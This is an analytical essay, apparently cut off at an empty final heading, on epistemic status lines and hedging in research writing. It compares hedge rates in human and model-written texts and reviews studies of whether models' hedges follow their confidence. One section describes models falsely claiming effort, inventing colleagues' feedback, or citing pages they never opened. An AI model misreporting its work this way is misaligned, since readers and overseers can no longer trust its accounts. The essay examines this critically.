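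This largely answers the objection about mixed standing, but it takes more work. Muehlhauser's most thorough example, a review of a malaria charity by the charity evaluator GiveWell, has 125 endnotes, and he considers that level of detail too much work for most analysts. He therefore recommends focusing on the claims the conclusion depends on most. The writer still has to pick those claims correctly, and a reader who disagrees about which ones matter may find that the claim they consider crucial has no label.

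### Does a caveat make the author more persuasive?

The journalist Ezra Klein raised a different worry on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He imagined a status line of 60% above 5,000 words of "super aggressive argumentation", and asked whether it would make readers careful or whether they might conclude that such a self-critical author must be right. He also thought that people often pull their percentages "out of thin air", and that the numbers make an argument sound more convincing than it should.

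If this is right, the line can do harm even when it is accurate. An author who believes a claim is 60% likely could leave readers 90% sure of it, because readers take the number as evidence of good judgement and then let the essay persuade them. Klein warned of this danger but gave no data. Experiments on how readers respond to hedges are only indirect evidence, because a hedge sits inside the sentence it weakens rather than in a separate line.

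Some defenders of status lines accept part of the objection. They warn that authors may feel the line is enough, and advise them to repeat important doubts in the body. Others suggest that the line could give the author's confidence before and after seeing the evidence, or name the assumption most likely to undermine the argument. The last suggestion seems the most promising because it gives readers something to examine and is harder to mistake for a general display of rationality.

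### A licence for careless work

Status lines also make it easier to publish things that aren't ready, which Zuegel gives as the reason for adopting them. Zuegel's researched essay on whether totalitarian government might make sense in a very small state, such as Singapore, went unpublished for years because Zuegel could argue the opposite equally well. Zuegel felt free to share the idea with a friend after giving a warning, and realised that a blog post could carry the same warning.

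Zuegel's essay defends the practice by arguing that people should be able to explore odd ideas without staking their identity on them. Readers who can see how an author reached a conclusion can also find the step they disagree with. Issa Rice, who uses Gwern's eight words on a personal site, argues in *Belief* that without a quick label, some pieces would stay unpublished because their authors won't make the effort to qualify every claim. Rice adds that even poor pieces occasionally contain a valuable insight.

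The defence works best when authors use the whole scale. Rice notes that a typical site publishes only what its author believes, so nearly everything on it would rate between "likely" and "certain". Readers would learn little from tags on such a site, or from an "exploratory" label on every post.

### When a model writes the line

A language model can produce any line in the table above. It may write "I spent about five hours on this" because human posts often begin that way, even if the work took three minutes. It may mention feedback from two colleagues who don't exist. In a research report, false claims about what the model read are probably the most damaging, since an agent may cite pages it never opened, as Singha Roy and colleagues found.

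Human authors can lie about effort too, but they generally know whether they read a paper, and other users can question them in the comments. A model may have no reliable record of what it did. Developers could partly solve this by taking the numbers of searches and opened pages from the software's log. Muehlhauser's vaguer kinds of support may also suit models well, because "a vague impression" from "various sources" is often a fair description of the basis for an answer when a model hasn't searched.

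Zuegel's defence of half-baked work is also weaker for AI-written research. A person who publishes a rough idea has at least found it interesting enough to spend an evening on, while a model can generate hundreds in that time, each with a status line marking it as tentative.

By March 2025, LessWrong's policy let established users write with AI help if they vouched for everything in the result and left out anything they couldn't verify or didn't understand. As a rough guideline, they were to spend at least one minute per 50 words.

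New rules replaced most of this in 2026. LessWrong now requires authors to put model output in a visually distinct block that names the model. This includes model text that a person edited and human text that a model substantially revised, but light editing is exempt. The rule exists because readers treat a post as testimony about what its author thinks. If someone asks why the author is so confident of a claim, it's a poor answer to say that a model wrote the sentence and the author isn't that confident. The announcement also warns that models add qualifiers when they edit, often changing the meaning without the author noticing, so a "may" in such a post might not reflect anyone's doubt.

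The new rules drop the general duty to vouch for everything and rely instead on keeping the author's words separate from the model's, so a model-written status line would belong inside a block. One commenter proposed letting authors declare that they stood by a text as if they had written it. A moderator replied that people, including experienced users, are surprisingly bad at judging whether this is true, but offered to consider exceptions before publication. This was the moderator's impression from handling posts, and no one in the discussion gave an error rate.

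LessWrong left the section on AI agents unchanged, and it still includes an explicit duty to vouch. An agent may contribute to a post only with a human who puts substantial thought into the post and "vouches for the result". There is a narrow exception for little-known information that could greatly benefit humanity.

The rules for human authors leave a gap in the labeling of status lines. Facts and arguments that a model found don't count as model output if a person writes the sentences. An author could therefore write "based on a review of forty papers" without having to label the line, even if a model did all the reviewing.

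## Hedges and boosters in academic prose by models and by people

A status line covers a whole essay, while hedges and boosters work inside single sentences. They are common and easy to find by computer, so linguists who compare model prose with human prose often count them. In some counts models hedge more than people, and in others less. Much of the disagreement seems to come from what the researchers counted and which texts they chose.

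### What hedges do in a research article

Most of these counts start from Hyland's view that researchers hedge to be precise, protect themselves and show respect for readers. Hyland's book *Hedging in Scientific Research Articles* (1998) draws on journal articles and interviews with research scientists.

A writer can use a hedge to be precise about what a claim says or about how likely it is to be true. A biologist who writes that reed beds remove "roughly" a third of the run-off is marking the figure as approximate, while one who writes that they "probably" reduce run-off is marking the claim as likely but not certain.

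Hedges such as "the data indicate" and "it seems" make it safer to speculate about what a result means. A paper with many hedges may therefore contain bolder claims than a paper with few, because someone who reports only measurements has little to hedge.

Researchers show respect for readers when they present a claim as a proposal, as in "We would suggest that reed beds help". In *Writing without conviction?*, Hyland treats this deference as part of how researchers get their claims accepted.

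A high count of hedges can mean weak evidence, bold speculation or politeness. Hyland also recognises hedges that don't depend on particular words, such as admitting that a method has limits or that little is known about a topic. "We tested only one lake" is a more useful warning than "may", but a search for hedging words would miss it.

### How researchers count them

A researcher chooses a list of words and uses software to count every occurrence in a collection of texts, or corpus. Converting the count to a rate per 1,000 words allows comparison between corpora of different sizes.

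*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), which covers 44 years of papers from a conference on human–computer interaction, uses a list of 57 hedges, from "apparently" to "usually". The paper acknowledges that its method counts a listed word whatever its function in the sentence, and that it treats a hedge inside a quotation as the quoting author's own.

A count of hedges based on a word list includes words that express no doubt. In "Participants may leave at any time", "may" gives permission, and in "we walked around the lake", "around" describes a path. The count also misses hedges whose words aren't on the list, such as "in some settings", which limits a claim.

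Researchers can remove many of the false matches by reading each one in its sentence. This doesn't help when a real hedge is in the wrong place. In "Reed beds, which may grow three metres tall, keep run-off out of the lake," a careful reader would accept "may" as a hedge, but it qualifies the height of the reeds and leaves the contested claim about run-off unhedged.

*Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reviews studies in which hedging varied by language, field and section of the article. A fair comparison therefore has to match the model's texts to the human ones on all three.

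### Comparisons of model and human texts

Pham (2026), in *Metadiscourse in ChatGPT-generated and human-written research articles in linguistics*, compared 100 articles from two linguistics journals with 100 that ChatGPT wrote on the same topics. The sample prompt tells ChatGPT to act as a linguistics researcher and write a 5,000-word article for a peer-reviewed journal. The prompt includes no data, so ChatGPT had to invent the findings. Pham doesn't name the version of ChatGPT. The human articles date from 2020 to 2024, so a model may have helped with some of the later ones. Two researchers cross-checked the metadiscourse markers and agreed on 96% of them.

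In *Hedges and Boosters in AI and Human Writing*, Shalevska compared 100 essays by an older model, ChatGPT-3.5, with 100 human sample essays. The prompts came from an educational website. Shalevska searched for only five hedges ("possibly", "might", "may", "could" and "seem") and five boosters ("clearly", "definitely", "certainly", "claim" and "obviously"). "Claim" is an odd choice of booster, since a writer who begins "Some people claim that" is usually avoiding endorsing what follows.

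Jiang and Hyland published five studies of the same two collections of essays. *Rethinking AI in writing pedagogy* (Hyland, 2026) describes the collections as 145 essays by British students and 145 by ChatGPT on the same topics, including boxing and the lottery. The sample prompt specifies essays of about 500 words in "a persuasive writing style". ChatGPT used fewer hedges and fewer boosters than the students. *Taking a stance* (Jiang and Hyland, 2026) adds that ChatGPT chose its expressions of stance from a narrower vocabulary. Because the five studies share the same essays, they provide only one result about hedging. The students' level is slightly unclear because the published abstract of *Taking a stance* calls them undergraduates, while an earlier version describes the essays as A-level work, which British pupils do at the end of school.

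| Comparison | Words (human / model) | Hedges per 1,000 words (human / model) | Boosters per 1,000 words (human / model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pham: journal articles | 729,535 / 233,561 | 2.06 / 3.43 | 0.90 / 0.96 |
| Shalevska: sample essays | 39,878 / 29,442 | 3.86 / 5.39 | 0.80 / 0 |
| Jiang and Hyland: student essays | 78,060 / 72,819 | Fewer in the model's essays | Fewer in the model's essays |

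Pham also reports each type of marker as a share of all the markers that convey the writer's attitude or address the reader. ChatGPT used slightly more boosters per word than the human authors did. Its boosters make up a smaller share of these markers, 19% compared with 24% in the human articles, only because it used so many hedges. Comparing shares therefore makes the human authors look more assertive.

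### Why the comparisons disagree

The studies may disagree partly because some compared articles and others compared essays. That can't be the whole explanation, because the two comparisons of essays also disagree on hedges. One found that ChatGPT used more hedges than people, and the other found that it used fewer. Both found that ChatGPT used fewer boosters.

The skill of the human writers could also matter, because a model may hedge less than experts but more than beginners. In *Saying More Than They Know*, Bakhshi (2026) compared one set of model essays with essays by both experts and non-experts, counting expressions that indicate a claim's basis or likelihood, such as "probably" and "according to". The experts' essays had about 28 per 100 sentences, the models' 24 and the non-experts' 18. A model can therefore appear to use too few of these expressions or too many, depending on which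 human writers it is compared with. But the writers' skill can't explain the disagreement in the table, where ChatGPT hedged more than published linguists and less than students.

The prompts also differed. Asking for persuasive essays might well discourage hedging, which would fit Jiang and Hyland's result. But it should also have encouraged boosters, and ChatGPT used fewer of those too.

The studies' different word lists probably explain more of the disagreement. "May" accounts for 134 of the 159 hedges that Shalevska found in ChatGPT's essays. Without it, the rates fall to 0.85 hedges per 1,000 words for ChatGPT and 2.43 for the human writers, which reverses the result. A longer list gives "may" less weight and finds more of the varied hedges that people use. Jiang and Hyland's finding that ChatGPT has a narrower vocabulary fits this explanation. Running one list over both sets of essays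 could test it.

Pham's result may partly reflect the articles' lengths. ChatGPT's articles averaged about 2,300 words and the human ones about 7,300. The long articles have more room for details of methods and results, which need few hedges, so the short ones may devote a larger share of their words to discussion and recommendations. The human rate is also surprisingly low. Shalevska found nearly twice as many hedges per 1,000 words in human essays despite searching for only five words, which suggests that Pham used a narrow list or was strict about which matches counted as hedges.

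Pham's examples show that sentences labelled as hedges can have little in common. In one of the human articles, the authors hedge their explanation of a finding when they write that better language skills "may have helped" students understand their courses. ChatGPT's hedge in "Future research might explore more disciplines" expresses no doubt about any finding. In another example, ChatGPT writes "The findings suggest", although nobody had carried out a study. Pham chose these sentences as illustrations, so they can't show what is typical, but each counts as one hedge in the totals.

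Comparing abstracts with abstracts would avoid some of the problems with length. El-Dakhs, Afzaal and Siyanova-Chanturia (2026) did this with 320 abstracts in applied linguistics in *A Genre-Based Comparison of Chat-GPT-Generated Abstracts Versus Human-Authored Abstracts*. But abstracts are short and may contain few hedges, so a study needs a lot of them to measure well how often hedges occur.

### Fewer hedges in machine-learning abstracts

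Jang, Lee and Choi (2026), in *SciZoom*, studied a far larger collection of 44,946 papers, published between 2020 and 2025 at four conferences on machine learning and language technology. They compared how often ten hedges, including "may", "suggest" and "likely", appeared in abstracts from before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The rate fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. Since the average abstract has 177 words, the rate fell from about one hedge in every three abstracts to one in every four.

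The drop is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. In a randomly drawn pair of abstracts, one from each period, the older one would have the higher rate of hedging about 54% of the time, with ties split evenly. Some conferences appear only in the later period, which could have distorted the overall figure. Jang and colleagues therefore checked the two conferences with papers from both periods and found that hedging fell by 31.1% at NeurIPS and 20.7% at ICLR.

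They also counted seven assertive verbs, such as "demonstrate", "achieve" and "outperform", and found almost no change. They argue that these verbs should have become more common if research norms had shifted towards confidence. They think the selective loss of hedges fits instead with models removing caution from the text. They state this more strongly in the introduction, where they claim the first large-scale evidence that writing with a model "produces" more confident prose, than in the analysis, where they say only that the pattern is "consistent with" this.

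The weaker wording is right. Verbs such as "achieve" and "outperform" mostly report results, which machine-learning abstracts have always done, so a change in norms could reduce hedging without making these verbs more common. The decline in hedging may also have begun before ChatGPT. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* cites a 2023 study by Yao and colleagues in which hedging decreased over time, apparently because scientists were promoting their work more.

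Comparing texts from before and after November 2022 can't separate a new effect from an existing trend. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Linguistic Shifts in Academic Writing*, addressed this problem by dividing 823,798 abstracts into 40 quarterly periods, 36 of them before ChatGPT's release. They measured features such as vocabulary, sentence structure and readability. Applying the same method to hedges would show whether the decline sped up after 2022. It would not rule out other causes, such as changes in research topics, which Jang and colleagues did not control for.

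The size of the fall is also hard to explain. Jang and colleagues cite an estimate by Liang and colleagues that models had substantially modified 22.5% of computer science abstracts by September 2024. Suppose that this share applied to the whole later period and that the other 77.5% kept the old rate of 1.88. Even if the modified abstracts contained no hedges at all, the average would be 0.775 × 1.88, or about 1.46, slightly above the observed 1.45. If models had modified half of the abstracts, they would need to have removed about 46% of the hedges from those abstracts, which is more plausible. The true share could be well above 22.5%, because machine-learning researchers may use models more than other computer scientists do and the collection includes papers from 2025. Authors who never used a model may also have picked up the newer style from papers they read.

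Models can delete hedges. In an example from *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), a model revising a student's essay for grammar removed the "perhaps" from "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". But according to the new LessWrong rules, models add qualifiers when they edit, and in Pham's articles ChatGPT hedged more than the human authors. To attribute the trend to models, researchers would need to know which abstracts a model had edited and compare them with the authors' drafts.

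### Performed hesitancy

Some phrases sound cautious without telling readers what is uncertain. Bakhshi calls them performed hesitancy and divides them into two types. Some invoke complexity, as in "deeply nuanced", and others refer to a perspective, as in "from a certain perspective", without saying which one or what difference it makes.

Bakhshi contrasts performed markers with genuine ones, which show how likely a claim is or what it is based on. Genuine markers include "might" and "probably", references to a source, and conditions such as "judging by the biopsy results". They also include "certainly" and "clearly", so a text full of boosters could score highly for genuine marking. "The effect of reed beds on run-off is complex" would count as performed, while "judging by two of the four trials, reed beds may reduce run-off" would count as genuine.

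The study covers 225 essays on subjects such as philosophy, psychology and technology policy. Experts wrote 75 of them for outlets such as *Aeon* and *The New Yorker*, and non-experts wrote another 75, all before ChatGPT's release. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the remaining 75 on questions drawn from the experts' essays. They were prompted to take a clear position, acknowledge a counterargument and "engage honestly with uncertainty".

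| Per 100 sentences | Experts | Non-experts | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine markers | 28.3 | 18.2 | 24.2 |
| Performed hesitancy | 5.7 | 5.8 | 11.4 |
| Genuine markers for each performed one | 5.0 | 3.1 | 2.1 |

The models used performed hesitancy about twice as often as either human group, though they still used genuine markers more often than performed ones. Despite the instruction to take a clear position, they left the question open at the end of 24% of their essays, compared with 8% for non-experts and under 3% for experts. Bakhshi suggests the models may have learned phrases such as "remains an open question" as a style of ending.

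The last row of the table comes from dividing the group averages. Bakhshi uses a different formula:

score = genuine markers per sentence / (performed markers per sentence + 1)

The added 1 prevents division by zero, but it is much larger than the rate of performed markers, which is only about 0.06 to 0.11 per sentence. The scores of 0.27 for experts, 0.22 for models and 0.17 for non-experts are therefore close to the rates of genuine markers alone. Models rank above non-experts on these scores, whereas dividing without the added 1 puts models last. Bakhshi also takes a score below 1 to mean that performed markers outweigh genuine ones, but all three groups score below 1 even though genuine markers are more common in each.

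The rates may be unreliable because Bakhshi used a language model to label the essays and didn't formally check its labels against those of human readers. The prompt may also have affected the results. Bakhshi thinks that asking for honesty about uncertainty probably reduced performed hesitancy, but it could equally have encouraged it, since a model with no specific doubt to report can still write that a question is complex. The four models didn't differ significantly, but with only 12 to 31 essays from each, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

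A deeper problem is that the categories depend on a phrase's wording. Bakhshi gives "It depends on how one defines causation" as an example of performed hesitancy, but it could be the right thing to say when a dispute turns on a definition. "The findings suggest" counts as genuine because it refers to evidence, even when ChatGPT invented the study. A model could therefore improve its score by replacing every "deeply nuanced" with "according to recent trials", even if it hadn't read any trials.

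### What a hedge count can show

Counting hedges is a good way to detect habits of style, such as ChatGPT-3.5's reliance on "may". It can also reveal extreme cases, such as a text with no hedges or with one in every sentence. Between those extremes, the rate of hedging doesn't show which claims the writer hedged.

Suppose a writer tells a council: "Fertiliser run-off will cause algal blooms in the lake. Restoring the reed beds may bring the trout back." The hedge is correctly placed on the speculative claim. Swapping "may" and "will" leaves the words and the rate of hedging unchanged, but the passage then casts doubt on the claim about run-off, which decades of measurements support, and presents the trout's return as certain.

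Across a whole literature review, a model could likewise use the same hedges as human authors, and as often, yet put every one on the wrong claim. To detect this, someone would first have to judge whether each claim is established, contested or speculative, as the shuffling test for decorative marks requires, and then check which claims the model hedged.

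## Whether hedges follow a model's own confidence

At a minimum, a hedge should reflect how confident the model is in a claim, whether or not the claim is true. If a model wrote "possibly" only when it was close to guessing, readers could tell from the word that the model was unsure, even though some of its firm answers would still be false. Researchers can test whether hedges match confidence without first sorting claims into established, contested and speculative, but they need an estimate of the model's confidence that doesn't depend on its wording.

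### Estimating confidence by asking again

Researchers usually get this estimate from repeated answers to the same question. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, collect 20 new answers to each question. A second model then compares each sentence of the original answer with each new answer. It gives a score x of 0 if the two are consistent, 1 if they are not, and 0.5 if it can't tell. The model's confidence in the sentence s is

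conf(s) = 1 − (1 / K) × Σ xₖ

where K is the number of new answers. Suppose a model writes that a lake is 40 metres deep. If 14 of the 20 new answers agree, 4 give another depth and 2 don't mention depth, the scores add up to 4 + 2 × 0.5 = 5, and the confidence is 1 − 5/20, or 0.75.

How consistently a model repeats an answer is an imperfect measure of its confidence, partly because it depends on how much randomness the software allows when the model picks each word. With almost no randomness, the model would give nearly the same answer every time and would seem certain of everything. Liu and Cohan use one standard setting and leave the effect of changing it to future work.

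The comparison can also give a high confidence score when a model consistently expresses doubt. Qwen3-32B, one model in the study, wrote "I am uncertain that Veselin Vujović was born in Belgrade, Serbia", and the method scored the model's confidence in this sentence at 1.00. The new answers probably expressed the same uncertainty, so the second model found no contradiction.

Other ways of estimating confidence give different results. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) tried several in *MetaFaith* but dropped them from the main experiments because the resulting estimates matched the models' wording poorly. If this choice biased the results, it probably made the hedges seem to follow the models' confidence more closely than they do.

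Consistency across repeated answers doesn't reliably separate correct answers from wrong ones either. Tao and colleagues tested a related measure, based on whether repeated answers mean the same thing, on three sets of factual questions. Across models and question sets, a randomly chosen correct answer got a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one about 67% to 82% of the time, where chance is 50%.

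### Two numbers for one hedge

Once each answer has a score, researchers can work out what a hedge means in a particular model's writing. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, use the accuracy of the answers that contain it:

accuracy(w) = (1 / |Q_w|) × Σ correct(q)

Here w is the hedge, Q_w is the set of questions whose answers contain it, |Q_w| is the number of those questions, and correct(q) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Liu and Cohan instead average the model's confidence in the sentences that contain the hedge:

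confidence(w) = (1 / S_w) × Σ conf(s)

S_w is the number of sentences with the hedge, and the sum runs over those sentences. Both studies calculate their figure separately for each model and each set of questions.

Neither formula requires a model to use hedges as people do. A model could write "perhaps" where a person would write "almost certainly", and readers could learn to allow for this if the model were consistent. An invented example shows what happens when it isn't. Suppose a model uses "perhaps" in five answers about biology and five about medieval history:

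| Subject | Model confidence in each answer | Average confidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.75 | 0.85 | 4 of 5 (0.80) |
| Medieval history | 0.60, 0.50, 0.45, 0.40, 0.30 | 0.45 | 2 of 5 (0.40) |

When the model writes "perhaps" in history answers, its confidence averages 0.45. A reader who knew this would misjudge its confidence in these answers by only 0.08 on average, but one who had learned from the biology answers that "perhaps" means 0.85 would be off by 0.40.

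### The same hedge in different tasks

Real models show this pattern too, usually in a milder form. Liu, Zong and colleagues tested seven models on seven question sets. When they used a hedge's accuracy on some questions to predict its accuracy on others, the average error was 8.2 percentage points within the same set and 17.7 across different sets. The models' numerical statements, such as "30% confident", had an average error of 16.6. Hedges were therefore more informative than numbers only to someone who already knew how the model used them on that kind of question.

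Few hedges were a strong sign that an answer was wrong. Only 4 of the 49 combinations of model and question set that Liu, Zong and colleagues studied had a reasonably common marker whose answers were right less than 10% of the time.

Liu and Cohan ran a larger test with 13 models and 11 datasets, including trivia, school science and the detection of false answers. They told the models to answer briefly, hedge precisely, and use at most one marker per sentence. Another model extracted the markers. Liu and Cohan discarded sentences with more than one marker, ignored markers that appeared fewer than ten times, and treated the absence of a hedge as its own marker.

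They measured the error as in the "perhaps" example, by comparing a marker's average confidence with the model's confidence in new sentences that contained it. They also checked whether markers kept the same order across datasets. In the last two columns below, 1 means the order never changed and 0 means the order in one dataset gave no information about the order in another.

| Model | Error within a task | Error across tasks | Stability of order, all sentences | Stability of order, hedged sentences only |
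|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

The error was larger across tasks than within them for all 13 models, and it increased most for GPT-5. But a model can have a small error even when its hedges are uninformative. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest error across tasks, but it was also one of the two models whose markers differed least in average confidence. If every hedge goes with roughly the same confidence, a reader can easily predict that confidence but learns little from the choice of hedge.

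For most models, the order of the markers looks stable across tasks only when unhedged sentences are included. Leaving them out lowers the correlation between tasks for 11 of the 13 models, and for Qwen3-32B it falls from 0.88 to 0.27. One fixed position in the order can create much of the apparent stability. If a model ordered five hedges at random in every task but was always most confident in its unhedged sentences, the correlation would still average 0.43. Llama 3.3 70B's order instead became more stable without the unhedged sentences.

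For most of these models, then, whether a sentence has a hedge is a better guide to the model's confidence than which hedge it has, but even this can mislead readers. On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, Qwen3-32B's average confidence in its unhedged sentences was 0.99. GPT-5's was 0.74, lower than the 0.81 for its sentences with "most likely", although readers would take the unhedged sentences as more certain.

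### Comparing "likely" with "possibly"

A reader who meets "likely" in one sentence and "possibly" in another will probably assume that the model is surer of the first. Liu and Cohan publish enough detail about Qwen3-32B to check this. The table gives its average confidence for four hedges in four of the datasets:

| Hedge | SimpleQA: hard factual questions | PopQA: facts about people and works, many obscure | HaluEval: spotting false answers | SciQ: science exam questions |
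|---|---|---|---|---|
| "probably" | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| "likely" | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| "might" | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| "possibly" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.86 |

The assumption holds on average when both sentences answer the same kind of question. The model's average confidence was higher for "likely" than for "possibly" in all 11 datasets, though in seven of them the gap was 0.10 or less. The order of other pairs varied between datasets. On SimpleQA, for example, the model was slightly more confident when it wrote "might" than when it wrote "probably".

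Individual sentences with different hedges also overlap a lot in confidence, which the averages don't show. On PopQA, confidence varied by about 0.17 around the average for "likely" and 0.16 around the average for "possibly". If both spreads are roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen "likely" sentence would have higher confidence than a randomly chosen "possibly" sentence only about 71% of the time.

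The comparison fails when the sentences come from different subjects. "Possibly" in an answer about school science corresponded to a confidence of 0.86, while "likely" in an answer about an obscure film or author corresponded to 0.63. In a literature review that covers both easy and hard topics, a reader who compares hedges from different paragraphs could therefore misjudge which claim the model was more confident about.

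Question difficulty explains part of this. For most of the models, the average confidence behind a given hedge was higher on datasets where the model answered more questions correctly. Readers could use this pattern if they knew how hard each question was for the model, but people asking about an unfamiliar subject usually don't.

### Choosing between "must" and "may"

A model might also misuse hedges because it hasn't fully learned what they mean. *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models* (Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen, 2025) tested this with short stories that need no outside knowledge. In one, a toy is in a red, green or blue box. The toy "must" be in the blue box if the story rules out red and green, but "may" be there if the story rules out only red.

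Li and colleagues tested eight models from the Llama and Qwen families, four small and four about ten times larger. The models chose correctly between "must" or "have to" and "may" or "might" in 51% to 95% of cases, where chance would give 50%. The larger models did better, and both families were better at recognising when something had to be true than when it was only possible. This pattern is worrying because a model that writes "must" where the evidence supports only "may" overstates its conclusion.

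Qwen2-7B had the worst result, with an overall accuracy of 51.2%. When two stories differed only in how much they ruled out, it got both right in just 2.4% of pairs. These two figures imply that it chose the same kind of word, "must" or "may", for both stories in almost 98% of pairs, so its choice carried almost no information about how much a story ruled out.

The models had more trouble with "know", "believe" and "doubt". They were given stories in which one character moves an object while another is away, and had to choose the verb that fits a statement about the object or about a character's belief. Accuracy ranged from 36% to 73%, and no model got all eight statements right for more than 6% of the stories.

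Li and colleagues cite an earlier study of a similar hidden-object task in which adults scored 97% to 100%, but they didn't test people on the stories they gave the models. Their best model came close to the adults' scores on "must" and "may". So a poor grasp of these words probably doesn't fully explain why large models hedge unreliably. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may well do better.

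### How sure a hedge sounds to people

Even a model that used hedges consistently would mislead readers who understood them differently. To learn how readers interpret hedges, researchers ask people to put a number on hedged sentences. In an earlier survey of 16 expressions that Liu and Cohan use, the median rating was 0.95 for "almost certain", 0.75 for "we believe", 0.70 for both "likely" and "probably", and 0.20 for "unlikely". Qwen3-32B's average confidence when it wrote "likely" ranged from 0.57 to 0.96, depending on the dataset.

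Tao and colleagues wanted more variety than a short list of phrases, so they asked four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, to write answers at five levels of confidence, from high confidence to refusing to answer. They sampled 10,000 of the resulting 40,000 sentences and had five people rate each one from 0 to 100.

Many raters were careless, and some gave 100 to sentences that declined to answer. Tao and colleagues therefore identified raters who followed the instructions on such sentences and calculated the average and spread of their ratings at each level. They then discarded any rating, from any rater, that was more than one standard deviation from that average. They kept only sentences with at least three remaining ratings, which left 1,622 sentences.

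This filter removes honest disagreement along with mistakes. It kept only 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings, and it favoured those that fitted the level the model was aiming for. The dataset is therefore a good guide to how a typical careful reader interprets a hedge, but it probably understates how much readers differ. Tao and colleagues say that 30% and 70% would both be reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple."

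### Asking a model to hedge

With a number for how sure a sentence sounds and another for how sure the model is, researchers can measure the gap between them. Liu, Yona and colleagues score an answer's faithfulness as

F = 1 − (1 / N) × Σ |dec(A) − conf(A)|

N is the number of claims in the answer. For each claim A, dec(A) is how certain the wording sounds, as scored by a second model whose scores were checked against human ratings, and conf(A) is the answering model's confidence, estimated by resampling. The scores are then averaged so that every level of confidence counts equally. A model that always sounded completely certain would score 0.5, because the gap between dec(A) and conf(A) would be 0 where its confidence was 1, rise to 1 where its confidence was 0, and average 0.5.

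Without an instruction to express uncertainty, the 16 models had average scores between 0.36 and 0.54. Many answers contained no hedges, even when the model's confidence was low. Simple instructions to express uncertainty raised the averages, to between 0.50 and 0.62 with the best instruction for each dataset.

MetaFaith uses one model to write a prompt that tells another model to reflect on its own confidence and express that confidence in its answer. This improved faithfulness by up to 61%. Human judges preferred the resulting answers to those from a simple request for uncertainty 83% of the time.

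These gains are hard to interpret because a model can score well on this measure even if its hedges don't reflect its confidence. If a model made every claim sound exactly 50% certain, the average gap would be only 0.25 and its score would be 0.75, higher than any model achieved on any dataset with the simple instructions. A higher score may therefore mean that a model has learned to match its hedges to its confidence, or only that it now sounds less sure of everything.

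Other results suggest that some of the gain is of the less useful kind. Liu and Cohan gave four models a similar prompt, which described the model as having "excellent self-awareness of its internal confidence". In all four, the average confidence behind different markers became more alike. For Llama 3.1 8B, the relative spread of these averages fell from 0.29 to 0.13, so readers could infer less about the model's confidence from its choice of hedge.

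The discriminability scores from Tao and colleagues avoid this problem, because constant hedging can't improve them. On SimpleQA, telling Claude Sonnet 4 to hedge when uncertain raised the chance that a correct answer would sound surer than a wrong one from 62% to 82%. For GPT-5, the same instruction raised it only from 50% to 53%. GPT-5's hedges improved when it reasoned for longer before answering.

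Training can help too. Tao and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on sentences whose hedges matched its confidence, as estimated from repeated answers. On a question set it hadn't trained on, the figure rose from 50% to 73% without any instruction to hedge. On new questions from SimpleQA, the set they drew on for training, it rose only from 48% to 58%.

### Questions with known answers

Most of these experiments use short questions with known answers, such as who wrote a book or which gas makes drinks fizzy. A literature review contains longer arguments, and its claims depend on what the model has read. Resampling is also harder to interpret for a research agent, because a second search may find different pages. The new report may then contradict the first because the sources disagree, even if the agent would have interpreted the original pages the same way.

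A model that passed every test of this kind could still mislead someone about the state of a field. Suppose a model was trained mostly on older papers that recommend reed beds, and all 20 of its new answers include the claim that reed beds keep run-off out of lakes. Its confidence is 1, so an unhedged sentence would match that confidence exactly. But if two of four field trials found no reduction, the claim is contested, and the unhedged sentence would mislead the council.

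A model may also write "possibly" about a fact that every specialist accepts, for example when it has seen little about a well-studied chemical and gives different answers each time it is asked. The word would accurately reflect how little the model knows, but a reader could easily take it to mean that scientists are unsure. To find such errors, researchers have to compare the model's wording with independent judgements of the evidence.

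## Whether stated evidence grades follow the evidence

In medicine, panels of specialists grade the evidence behind many tests and treatments. Researchers can ask a model to grade the same claims and compare its grades with the panels' independent judgements. A model that can't tell strong evidence from weak when asked directly is unlikely to use "may" and "clearly" correctly in its own prose.

### What a grade rates

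One common scheme is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluation). As *Can Resistance Training Prevent Breast Cancer-Related Lymphedema?* describes it, reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low after considering five kinds of problem. Suppose several trials find that a drug relieves knee pain in elderly people. Reviewers would trust the result less if:

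- the patients knew who was getting the drug (risk of bias)
- the trials disagreed (inconsistency)
- the patients were young athletes (indirectness)
- there were too few patients to measure the effect well (imprecision)
- unfavourable trials had probably gone unpublished (publication bias).

A grade therefore applies to a body of evidence and a precise question. The same evidence might give high certainty that a treatment brings some relief, but low certainty that the relief is large enough to matter to patients. In a piece for the EBHC Conference, specialists building an AI tool for GRADE say a human reviewer still has to specify the question, the threshold for rating certainty and the source for patients' baseline risk. A one-sentence claim usually includes none of these details.

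Strong evidence can also support a recommendation against a treatment. The American Heart Association rates the strength of a recommendation separately from the level of evidence behind it, as Wang and Chen (2025) explain in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*.

### Reading a grade from inside a model

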